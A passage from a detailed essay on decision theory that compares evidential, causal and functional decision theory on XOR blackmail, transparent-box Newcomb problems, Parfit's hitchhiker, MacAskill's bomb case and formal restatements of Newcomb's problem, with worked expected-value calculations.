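
1. There are no termites, and she will pay.
2. There are termites, and she will not pay.

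He explains this rule in the letter. The letter arrives, and she has to decide whether to pay.

Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *termite dilemma*, objects to the name because the case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything if the recipient refuses to pay.

### What each policy makes possible

The agent's policy is her plan for what to do given each thing she might observe. Here it comes down to whether she would pay if the letter came. Letter and termites can combine in four ways, and each policy makes two of them possible. With a 1% chance of termites, they are:

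| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Her expected losses are:

Pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The chance of termites is the same in both rows. All that a payer gets for her extra $990 is that the letter comes when the house is sound instead of when it has termites. (Levinstein and Soares's formula gives $11,000 for paying, because it charges her the $1,000 even when no letter comes.)

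Soares and Fallenstein's original version had higher stakes. A stock-trading AI system assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who can predict its behaviour from its source code asks for $100 million. By the same calculation, a system that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

### Why only EDT pays

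An EDT agent who receives the letter conditions on it and on each act in turn. If she pays, she certainly has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she certainly has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays. Yudkowsky points out that the predictor can seek out EDT agents whose houses have no termites and collect $1,000 from each.

Let p be the probability a CDT agent assigns to having termites after she receives the letter. She expects to lose p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 if she pays and p × $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she refuses. As in Death in Damascus, p depends on what she expects to do, but here her reasoning is stable because refusing is $1,000 cheaper for every p. Once she realises she will refuse, she can infer that she has termites. Yudkowsky describes the letter as a valuable free warning for such an agent.

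An FDT agent considers what would happen if her algorithm returned "pay" on receiving the letter, and what would happen if it returned "refuse". The output affects whether the letter is sent but not whether the house has termites. Her expected loss is $10,990 if it returns "pay" and $10,000 if it returns "refuse", so she refuses.

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that CDT and FDT agents refuse for different reasons. Suppose each has refused, found termites, and been asked what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. In that case the predictor, who is supposed to make no mistakes, would have made one. The FDT agent answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and never sent the letter, though she would still have had termites.

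Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this case to the smoking lesion because the tickle defence doesn't help EDT here. Self-knowledge removed the correlation between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion, but in XOR blackmail the predictor's honesty and accuracy guarantee the correlation between the agent's reply and the termites. Given the letter, "I will refuse" and "I have termites" are both true or both false, however well she knows herself. Making her certain that she will refuse could stop her from paying, since she then couldn't condition on paying. Yudkowsky and Soares cite James Joyce's objection that EDT can't be the correct theory if it needs someone else to identify the best act and persuade the agent that she will choose it.

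Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that ratification doesn't help, because an EDT agent pays even if she knows that she will pay. Whether this is true depends on how she evaluates a change of mind. To test paying under Skyrms's precise version of Jeffrey's test, she evaluates both acts using the probabilities she would have after deciding to pay. Those probabilities rule out termites, so refusing would save her $1,000. Paying is therefore not ratifiable, but refusing is. Yudkowsky and Soares are right only if she also conditions on the change of mind, because refusing would then imply that there are termites. An EDT agent can therefore escape XOR blackmail by insisting on acts that pass this version of the test, but she then has to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

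Isaacs and Levinstein agree that XOR blackmail shows that EDT recommends managing the news, but they think a case without an exotic predictor shows it better. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. A light flashes in each of two rounds, and it is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% after heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. His captors then erase his memory of the round, and he is sure he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

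If he doesn't pay, a red flash means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the two flashes must be either red and red, or green and red. The chance of torture is still 90% if they are red and red, because the second flash was rigged, but only 50% if they are green and red, because the flashes cancel out. Paying therefore lowers his probability of torture without affecting the coin, so EDT recommends it, while CDT and FDT do not. The case involves no unusual predictor, but Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation relies on a disputed view of how to weigh evidence when one doesn't know which round it is.

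### A predictor who is wrong 1% of the time

Now suppose that 1% of the predictor's forecasts are wrong, for payers and refusers alike and whether or not there are termites. He still follows his rule, but with his forecast in place of what she will actually do. A payer then gets the letter with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802, so the expected losses are:

Pay: $10,000 + 0.9802 × $1,000 = $10,980.20

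Refuse: $10,000

FDT still recommends refusing. So does CDT, because paying still costs $1,000 and changes nothing else. An EDT agent who has the letter calculates:

P(termites | letter, pay) = 0.0001 / 0.9802 ≈ 0.0001

P(termites | letter, refuse) = 0.0099 / 0.0198 = 0.5

She expects to lose about $1,102 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses, so she still pays.

In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares guessed that even a predictor who is right 51% of the time could get an EDT agent to pay if termites cost enough more than the payment. He was right, though $1,000,000 is not quite enough when the chance of termites is 1%. At 51% accuracy, refusing raises the agent's probability of termites by only 0.08 percentage points, and avoiding that increase is worth $792 to her. She would pay $1,000 if termites cost more than about $1.26 million, or if the predictor's accuracy were above about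 51.3%.

### Whether paying is best once the letter has come

The commenter suspected that XOR blackmail contradicts itself when the predictor is perfect. Someone who never pays gets the letter only if she has termites. But if she has the letter and pays, she can't have termites, because otherwise the predictor would have been wrong. So she seems able to change whether her house has termites now. The commenter concluded that refusing is the best strategy before any letter has come, but paying is best once she knows she has it. The commenter attributed the strangeness to intervening on the algorithm while conditioning on a fact that depends on it.

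That diagnosis is correct, and the probabilities show what goes wrong:

P(termites | do(output = pay)) = P(termites | do(output = refuse)) = 0.01

P(termites | do(output = pay), letter) = 0

P(termites | do(output = refuse), letter) = 1

Whether the letter arrives depends on both the termites and the output. Two independent facts can become correlated for someone who learns about an effect they share. If either smoke or a burglar can set off an alarm, a person who hears it and finds no smoke should suspect a burglar, even though clearing away smoke doesn't attract burglars. Similarly, the 0 and the 1 reflect which houses get letters under each policy, not any control the output has over the termites.

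Neither CDT nor FDT combines the two operations in this way. A CDT agent conditions on the letter but intervenes on her act, which comes after the letter. An FDT agent intervenes on her output, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's equation she uses the observation only to select which output to vary. This restriction made no difference in Newcomb's problem, but here it keeps an FDT agent from paying.

An EDT agent therefore pays once the letter has arrived. This is hard to reconcile with the commenter's later remark that an agent who has learned something about her situation should do whatever is then best for her "as per CDT", because a CDT agent refuses both before and after the letter comes. The EDT agent is the one who changes her view, since before any letter she would pay up to $990 for a binding commitment to refuse that the predictor took into account.

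Soares therefore denied that paying is ever the best strategy. Paying has no effect on the termites, so an agent who pays wastes $1,000, whatever she has learned. He advised the agent to compare the two whole policies even while she is holding the letter. The commenter had wanted to start from a stated probability of termites and see whether the strategy could change without changing that probability. The two rows of the table show that it can.

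### How a decision can make an outcome inconsistent

Soares agreed that the agent can induce a contradiction, but he thought that this was true of every decision. A deterministic agent considers several acts and performs one. A complete enough description of the agent and her surroundings would rule out all the others, so deliberating always means thinking about things that cannot happen. (How to suppose a false output without also deriving absurdities is a separate, formal difficulty.)

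Soares thinks choosing works this way. A simple decision algorithm models the outcome of each available act and returns the act with the best one. Returning a worse act would contradict the algorithm's definition. He compared this to writing a program that does tax returns, where the programmer arranges things so that the computer can't do anything else without contradiction.

In XOR blackmail, the predictor finds that a house is sound and considers what its owner would do if she got the letter. If she would refuse to pay, a letter and no termites can't occur together, so he doesn't send it, and she never sees this happen. If an owner who would refuse does get the letter, she has termites, and refusing won't get rid of them. In Soares's words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Levinstein compared this to backward induction in game theory, which begins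 by asking what players would do at a point that rational players may never reach.

Soares used another example to show that the consistency of a problem can depend on which agent faces it. An agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking her brain and making her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital check-up. She also knows that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit her.

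An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would mean a ray had hit her and left her $900 worse off, so she takes the $1. Her choice makes the description true. A CDT agent sees that taking the money can't cause a ray to have hit her, so she takes the $100. The description is therefore false of her, so nobody could have put her in that situation. The same goes for an FDT agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a version in which nobody tells the agent how she will choose, so an EDT agent's choice depends on what she expects of herself. If she is sure that she would normally take the $100, taking the $1 would be evidence that a ray had hit her, so she takes the $100. She takes the $1 only if she is extremely confident that she would normally take it. If rays hit one agent in a million, she prefers the $1 when the chance that she would normally take the $100 is nine in a million, but she prefers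 the $100 when that chance is ten in a million. The example is therefore a weaker objection to EDT than XOR blackmail, which works on EDT agents who are quite unsure what they will do.

### Is it a fair test if some agents can't face it?

Soares considered it a virtue in a decision theory if a description of a bad outcome turns out to be inconsistent for agents who follow the theory. The commenter had defended CDT in a similar way, arguing that Death in Damascus rules out rational agents and so can't count against them. The two claims differ in what happens when somebody tries to put the agent in the problem, and an inconsistency is to her credit only if it leaves her better off. A CDT agent whom somebody tries to put in the cosmic-ray problem gets $100. A CDT agent in Damascus may not fit the description either, since she can't hold correct beliefs and also settle on a city, but Death still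 finds her.

XOR blackmail passes this test because every kind of agent can receive the letter, though some receive it more often than others. Of 10,000 homeowners who would pay, the 9,900 without termites get letters, while of 10,000 who would refuse, only the 100 with termites do.

Among all 20,000 homeowners, refusers lose $990 less on average than payers. This comparison is fair because 1% of houses in each group have termites, so both groups have the same opportunities. A follower of EDT could revive the argument from results by comparing only the homeowners who get the letter, since those who pay lose $1,000 each and those who refuse lose $1,000,000 each. But the payers who get the letter have sound houses, and the refusers who get it have termites. That comparison is unfair for the reason Wells gave about Newcomb's problem, that the two groups don't have the same opportunities.

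Judging what is fair is harder when one kind of agent never faces the problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent wires her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. EDT and CDT agents pay, because the program is already running when they hear of it. An FDT agent would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never blackmails an FDT agent.

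In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls refusing to pay in such cases insane. He argues that someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar should pay, because it is too late to choose not to be blackmailed. A reader replied that nearly all the cases in which FDT agents do worse are logically impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant his predictors to be very reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent can still be blackmailed.

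The numbers in mechanical blackmail support his point. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusers lose an average of $900, while payers always lose $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but with their payoffs she should pay only above 0.1%.) The few refusers who do get blackmailed lose $1,000,000 when they could have paid $1,000. Their situation is consistent, so Soares can't dismiss it as one that an FDT agent makes impossible. He has to argue that the loss is worth accepting because it is so rare.

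Schwarz prefers to judge theories by their results across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He thinks CDT generally does better than FDT by this standard, at least for selfish agents, but admits he can't prove the standard is right. The choice of standard matters less in XOR blackmail. Refusing has the lower expected loss before any letter comes, and someone who already has the letter is $1,000 better off refusing, whether or not she has termites.

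## Transparent boxes, where the agent sees the prediction before choosing

In a variant of Newcomb's problem from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see what was predicted, whereas the homeowner in XOR blackmail has to infer the prediction from the letter. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees both boxes full and has to choose between taking both and taking only box B.

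### What each policy earns

The agent may find box B full or empty, and in either case she can take the $1,000 or leave it, so she has four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about every kind of agent, they earn:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
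| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

Leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box gains nothing, because the forecast concerns only what she would do if box B were full. The serious candidates are therefore:

Leave it if box B is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Always take it: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Leaving the $1,000 when box B is full is the better policy if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.025%. This threshold is slightly lower than the 50.05% of the original problem because an agent who sees that box B is empty can still take the $1,000.

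In some versions, the predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent will take one box, without specifying what the agent will see when choosing. An agent could then adopt the policy of taking only box B if and only if it is empty. If the predictor fills the box, this agent takes both, and if she leaves it empty, the agent takes only box B, so either prediction is wrong. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, report that one philosopher dealt with this by forbidding such policies. They prefer to require that accurate predictions depend on the agent's policy and not on the agent's act. Yudkowsky and Soares's rule meets this requirement, since what the agent would do on seeing a full box is a fact about the agent's policy. The anonymous commenter was therefore right to suspect that some problems with accurate predictors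 are inconsistent, but a more careful statement of the rule makes this one consistent, and the theories still disagree about it.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this problem is equivalent to one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and won't help someone she expects to break it. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once they reach the city, the agent must decide whether to pay.

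| Parfit's hitchhiker | Payoff | Transparent boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued, pays | −$1,000 | Box B full, leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rescued, doesn't pay | $0 | Box B full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Box B empty, takes the $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each payoff on the right is $1,001,000 higher than the one on the left, so the differences between outcomes are the same. On average, an agent who would pay loses $10,990, and one who wouldn't loses $990,000. The two policies with transparent boxes also differ by $979,010.

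Some philosophers nevertheless think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the two descriptions draw attention to different things, such as the money left in a box or death in the desert, and note that the hitchhiker would be betraying someone who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But betrayal can also change the payoffs. If an agent would give up more than $1,000 to avoid cheating her rescuer, CDT and EDT recommend paying too. She can consistently pay the driver and take both boxes if she thinks she owes the predictor nothing. The problems are equivalent only for an agent who cares about nothing except money and survival.

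### Why EDT agents now take both boxes

In the original problem, an EDT agent takes one box because this is good news about what the opaque box contains. With transparent boxes she already knows, so her act tells her nothing more:

E(V | full, leave the $1,000) = $1,000,000

E(V | full, take both) = $1,001,000

A CDT agent who intervenes on her act gets the same two figures, and she and the EDT agent both take both boxes. A predictor can easily work this out, so the agents will usually find box B empty. The argument from results, which one-boxers use against CDT, therefore also applies to EDT here.

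An FDT agent who sees a full box intervenes on her algorithm's output for that observation. If the output is "leave the $1,000", the predictor has probably foreseen this and filled the box. If it is "take both", the predictor has probably left the box empty. Her expected payoffs are the same as above, $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking both, so she leaves it.

The FDT agent can see the million, yet when she considers taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which box B is probably empty. If it were empty, she would never act on the output she is considering, because that output is her response to seeing a full box. Schwarz objects that in cases like blackmail, FDT evaluates an act by looking only at scenarios in which the agent doesn't perform it. He thinks FDT's defenders should therefore describe these scenarios only as what would happen if FDT recommended the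 act, not as what would happen if the agent performed it.

### Which part of FDT leads to one-boxing

FDT departs from CDT in two ways. The agent intervenes on her algorithm's output instead of her act, and she doesn't condition on what she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues separate these ideas with mechanised causal graphs, a notation in which the agent's decision rule has a node of its own. They call a theory updateless if the agent picks the policy that is best by her beliefs before observing anything, and updateful if she picks an act after conditioning on her observation. Either kind of theory can use conditioning, ordinary causal intervention, or an intervention that also follows logical links, which makes six theories:

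| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the choice depends only on whether the theory is updateless. An updateless CDT agent takes one box without appealing to logical links, because its policy is an ordinary cause of the prediction. An updateful FDT agent follows logical links but conditions on seeing the box full, so it takes both. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT's answer here comes from its updatelessness rather than its special notion of causation. That notion matters in the twin dilemma, where neither twin's policy physically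 causes the other's.

This result counts against the commenter's claim that intervening on the algorithm was the only missing step. With transparent boxes, two people can agree to intervene on the algorithm and still disagree, because only one of them conditions on the full box.

It also means that a person can favour leaving the $1,000 without relying on a general account of logical counterfactuals, which FDT still lacks. According to MacDermott and colleagues, updateless CDT needs only a causal model that includes the agent's policy. In principle, researchers could build one by randomly assigning policies to agents and recording how the agents fared, as long as the predictor examined them after they received their policies.

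To be updateless, an agent has to choose a policy instead of an act and evaluate it using the probabilities she had before she looked. If she compares policies but conditions on seeing the full box, taking both boxes still earns $1,001,000 and leaving the $1,000 earns $1,000,000, because the only part of a policy that then affects her payoff is her choice on seeing a full box.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's equation, the agent chooses an output for the observation she has made, and relies on her existing beliefs about what she would do after any other. They prefer a version in which she chooses a whole policy, but say this makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents. Suppose two copies of an agent receive cards marked 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. An agent who chooses a whole policy can settle on "left for card 1, right for card 2". If she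 chooses only her output for card 1, she has to guess what her output for card 2 would be, and the two copies' guesses may lead them to press the same button. With transparent boxes she doesn't need to guess, because leaving the $1,000 beside a full box is better whatever she would do with an empty one.

### Precommitment and the value of information

Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for leaving the $1,000. First, EDT and CDT agents would both bind themselves to leave it if they could do so before the forecast. The commitment would raise their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so they would pay up to $979,010 for it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if binding oneself is rational, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one were bound, which requires no payment and doesn't require the agent to foresee the problem. They also expect a correct theory to recommend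 its own use, whereas CDT recommends that agents stop using it for future problems of this kind. Some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept this consequence and hold that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another.

A two-boxer can reply, as in the original problem, that a reason to commit to one-boxing before the prediction is not a reason to leave the $1,000 afterward.

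Another argument starts from the view, common among economists, that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, because with box B hidden she would face the original problem and take one box. If the predictor forecasts what she will do while wearing it, the blindfold raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. An FDT agent would prefer to see, but seeing raises her expected winnings by only $10, because she gains $1,000 on the 1% of occasions when box B is empty. This is a good argument against EDT, but it doesn't count against CDT, whose followers take both boxes with or without a blindfold.

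Yudkowsky and Soares think these arguments get their force from a simpler one, that FDT agents end up with more utility. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and they find it strange to call a theory correct if a loving parent would hide its textbooks. A causal theorist could share the parent's wish, for the same reason she would pay to bind herself, and still think her daughter should take both boxes when she sees that both are full.

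### Best beforehand, or best from now on

The commenter in the exchange MIRI published gave a similar reply, that FDT is best ex ante, meaning before the prediction or observation, but an agent who cares about her own life from now on, and not about other instances of her algorithm, should choose ex post, as CDT recommends. Neither side disputes that, with transparent boxes, leaving the $1,000 is $979,010 better ex ante and $1,000 worse ex post.

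Soares replied that it is clearly in a person's interest to commit now to acting as FDT recommends in every problem that begins in her future. He has made this commitment himself, and he thinks all CDT agents should agree with it in principle. They will make an exception for problems that began in the past. For example, a CDT agent who has reformed in this way will still defect against a copy of herself in a dilemma that began before the reform. Soares argues that this exception can cost an arbitrary amount, and illustrates it with retrocausal blackmail, a case from his paper with Fallenstein:

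1. An honest researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy AI system.
2. The system learns of the situation and has a chance to modify itself.
3. The researcher predicts whether the system will pay her $100 million if she releases a virus. She takes into account that it may have modified itself.
4. If she is confident that it will pay, she releases the virus, which will cause $150 million of damage to each of them unless the system pays.

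Suppose that the system follows CDT. When it gets the chance to modify itself, the researcher already has the original code, and no modification can change her copy. It therefore treats the probability of a release, d, as fixed, and expects these losses:

Remain willing to pay: d × $100 million

Modify itself so that it will refuse: d × $150 million

The system remains willing to pay. The researcher works this out from its original code, releases the virus and collects $100 million. An FDT system treats her forecast as depending on its algorithm's output, so it refuses to pay. She foresees this and doesn't release the virus.

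Refusing can be better than paying in this case even if the predictor is far from perfect. Suppose the researcher always releases the virus against systems that would pay, and mistakenly releases it against a fraction e of those that would refuse. Refusing then costs e × $150 million on average, which is less than the $100 million payment as long as e is below two thirds. In mechanical blackmail, the corresponding limit was 0.1%.

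The example partly meets the commenter's objection, because the system itself, not some other instance, later loses the $100 million. But a CDT system would deny that modifying itself could have saved the money. Soares grants that this position is consistent, and that no argument could persuade a true CDT agent to use another theory for problems that began in its past. He intends the example for people who have not settled on a theory, and who may think something has gone wrong if a system passes up the chance to make itself a bad target.

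Soares also considers someone who sees two full boxes and finds the extra $1,000 too tempting. He thinks this would show only that some people lack the willpower to follow the correct decision theory, just as some may lack the will to follow the correct moral theory. He believes he could leave the $1,000, much as people keep promises. But the commenter questioned whether people should follow FDT, and this reply only addresses whether they can.

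### A box that visibly holds a bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which following FDT has a far worse result than losing $1,000. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right, and left it empty if the prediction was Left. The predictor has a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion, and left a note explaining that the prediction was Right and that the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

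CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, because if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and Left would be empty. He thinks this is worse than any advice that CDT or EDT gives. The recommendation violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. FDT already violates this principle with transparent boxes, where the agent knowingly leaves $1,000 behind, but the violation is much harder to accept when there is a bomb.

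Let L be the cost of burning to death, in dollars. An agent who would take Left even after seeing the bomb there has an expected loss of L ÷ 10²⁴. One who would take Right loses $100 almost every time. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless L exceeds $10²⁶. If L is only $1,000,000, the figure used for death in other cases, FDT recommends taking Left as long as the predictor's error rate is below about 0.01%.

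This calculation assumes that the simulated agent also sees a bomb in Left, which MacAskill doesn't specify. The answer depends on it:

| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb | Simulated agent sees an empty Left box |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left whatever it holds | Dies once in 10²⁴ times | Dies once in 10²⁴ times |
| Take Left only if it is empty | Pays $100 almost every time | Pays $100 once in 10²⁴ times |

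MacAskill's case is ambiguous about what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty box, the best policy is to take Left only when Left is empty, so an FDT agent who sees the bomb takes Right, and all three theories agree. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, FDT recommends taking Left, and the dispute remains. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity with a version called Bomb*, in which the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

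Another forum post, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, defends FDT by stressing that the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure. This doesn't answer MacAskill, who uses that dependence to work out what FDT recommends and finds the recommendation absurd.

A defender of FDT can also point to the odds. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns to death and the rest save $100, so the defender can argue that objecting to FDT because of that one agent is like objecting to a good bet because it sometimes loses. However, a gambler who has lost can't take back her stake, while the agent looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live. The defender will answer that the predictor almost certainly plants a bomb for any agent willing to do that. This is true, but it is again a reason for having the policy of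 taking Left, and MacAskill asks whether the agent should carry it out now.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives up the claim that decision theory itself requires taking Left. It still advises taking Left, but for a separate reason, something like cooperating with one's past self, and argues that this makes the advice less counterintuitive. CDT can still be an account of what is best for the agent now. But an agent who sees no reason to cooperate with her past self will presumably take Right, and the post then needs an argument that she is making a mistake.

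MacAskill also argues that FDT is badly underspecified, partly because he doubts there is any fact about which physical systems run the same algorithm. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to a more recent attack on FDT by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, grants that FDT's definitions have problems. Its author thinks well-defined variants can achieve what FDT attempted, and sketches a "pragmatic" one. Better definitions alone will not remove the objection from Bomb*, which applies to any updateless theory. An updateless CDT agent would also take Left, since her policy causes the forecast, while an updateful FDT agent would condition on the bomb and take Right.

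### Judging acts, policies and agents

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are unclear about what they are evaluating when they claim that FDT gets the most utility. A theorist can evaluate acts, rules, characters or decision procedures, and can judge one of these by way of another. Some rule-consequentialists, for example, rank sets of moral rules by their consequences, then judge an act by whether it conforms to the best set, even if breaking a rule would do more good. FDT looks similar if the agent ranks policies by expected results and then performs whatever act the best policy requires. MacAskill objects that the best policy can require an act that is worse for the agent than another she could perform.

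Schwarz also points out that an agent who sees a million in box B does better by following CDT than by following FDT. He says the same about an agent who sees an empty box, but under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule an FDT agent who sees an empty box also takes the $1,000. FDT agents do better only if the comparison takes into account that they find the box full more often. Schwarz agrees that this comparison can be sensible. It amounts to asking which decision rule an engineer should give an agent to maximize its lifetime utility.

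Schwarz doubts that an engineer designing an agent should give it FDT, because she could change the agent's goals instead. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, so a blackmailer who knows this won't target it. A CDT agent that cared enough about keeping its word would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, so the driver would rescue it. Such an agent would still take both transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks almost nobody ever faces that choice. His proposal explains why paying the driver seems reasonable to many people who would take both boxes. It doesn't help an agent whose goals are already fixed and purely selfish, and Schwarz allows such agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT in a world like ours.

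In his last case, FDT's recommendation differs from the answer to the engineer's question. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance that the man would never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his place would stay childless and be happier.

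The man's knowledge that he exists plays the same role as the sight of a full box, and an FDT agent doesn't condition on either. A defender of FDT can point out that the CDT agent is better off only because his father followed a different theory. In a family that had always followed CDT, the father would have stayed childless too. Yudkowsky and Soares could also call the problem unfair, since the outcome depends on the father's behaviour as well as the son's. But an engineer designing the son couldn't change the father's behaviour, and would do better to give the son CDT. So appealing to what an engineer would choose supports FDT only when the prediction depends on the agent she is designing, as it does with transparent boxes.

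## Newcomb's problem written as equations

MacAskill complained that defenders of FDT don't make clear what they are evaluating. Other writers think the whole debate is vague, and some have tried to fix this by restating Newcomb's problem in equations. These writers don't even agree on how to express the predictor's accuracy.

### What "accurate" means

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) describes an agent who believes the forecast of her choice will almost certainly be correct. This could mean that she expects a correct forecast whichever choice she makes, or only that correct forecasts are common overall. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing is right 99% of the time without examining anyone, and he never fills the opaque box. Taking only the opaque box then yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000, so EDT, CDT and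 FDT agents who know how he works all take both.

Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, a reprint of a 1975 article, argued that the problem is underspecified for a similar reason. According to Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean only that the overall probability of a correct forecast is close to 1. An EDT agent needs the probability of a correct forecast given each choice, which the overall probability doesn't determine, so Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution.

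He was right that the overall figure is not enough, but a little more information usually settles what an EDT agent will do. Keep the population in which 99% take both boxes, keep the overall accuracy at 99%, and suppose that the predictor recognises a fraction a of the one-boxers. To stay at 99%, he must wrongly fill the box for a fraction a/99 of the two-boxers. An EDT agent then calculates:

One box: a × $1,000,000

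Two boxes: (a/99) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better once a exceeds about 0.00101. The predictor only has to recognise slightly more than one one-boxer in a thousand.

Neal prefers the reading used earlier for the 99% predictor, who is right with the same probability R about people who take one box and people who take both. R measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people make each choice. But a high R doesn't guarantee that a forecast of one-boxing is reliable. If R is 99% and 10,000 people play, of whom 9,900 take both boxes, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 99 of the 100 one-boxers and for 99 of the two-boxers, so half of those forecasts are wrong.

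Neal adds a condition about what the agent knows. The figure R describes people in general, but a particular agent might know that she has a headache, or that she hated her decision theory course. If B is everything she knows, Neal requires that:

P(correct | one box, B) = P(correct | two boxes, B) = R

This rules out the tickle defence, the argument that an agent's self-knowledge removes the correlation between her act and the forecast. If self-knowledge did remove it, the two probabilities in Neal's condition would add up to 1, and R could only be 50%.

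### Two games with different joint distributions

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the paradox to a different gap in the English. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. (Gregory Benford had written papers with Newcomb, and reports that Newcomb himself would have taken only the opaque box.)

Let y be the agent's choice and g the predictor's forecast. There are two ways to write their joint probability as a product:

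P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Fearful uses the upper equation. He thinks the predictor sets P(g | y), the accuracy of the forecast for each choice, and he sets only P(y). If the forecast always matches his choice, he gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. Realist uses the lower equation. He thinks the predictor sets P(g) and he sets P(y | g). Since he doesn't know the forecast, his probability of taking both boxes must be the same for every forecast. Two-boxing then earns him $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the value of P(g).

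Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability α about each choice, and that the agent takes both boxes with probability z, where z is neither 0 nor 1. If her choice were independent of the forecast, as in Realist's game, the odds of two-boxing against one-boxing would be the same after either forecast:

αz / ((1 − α)(1 − z)) = (1 − α)z / (α(1 − z))

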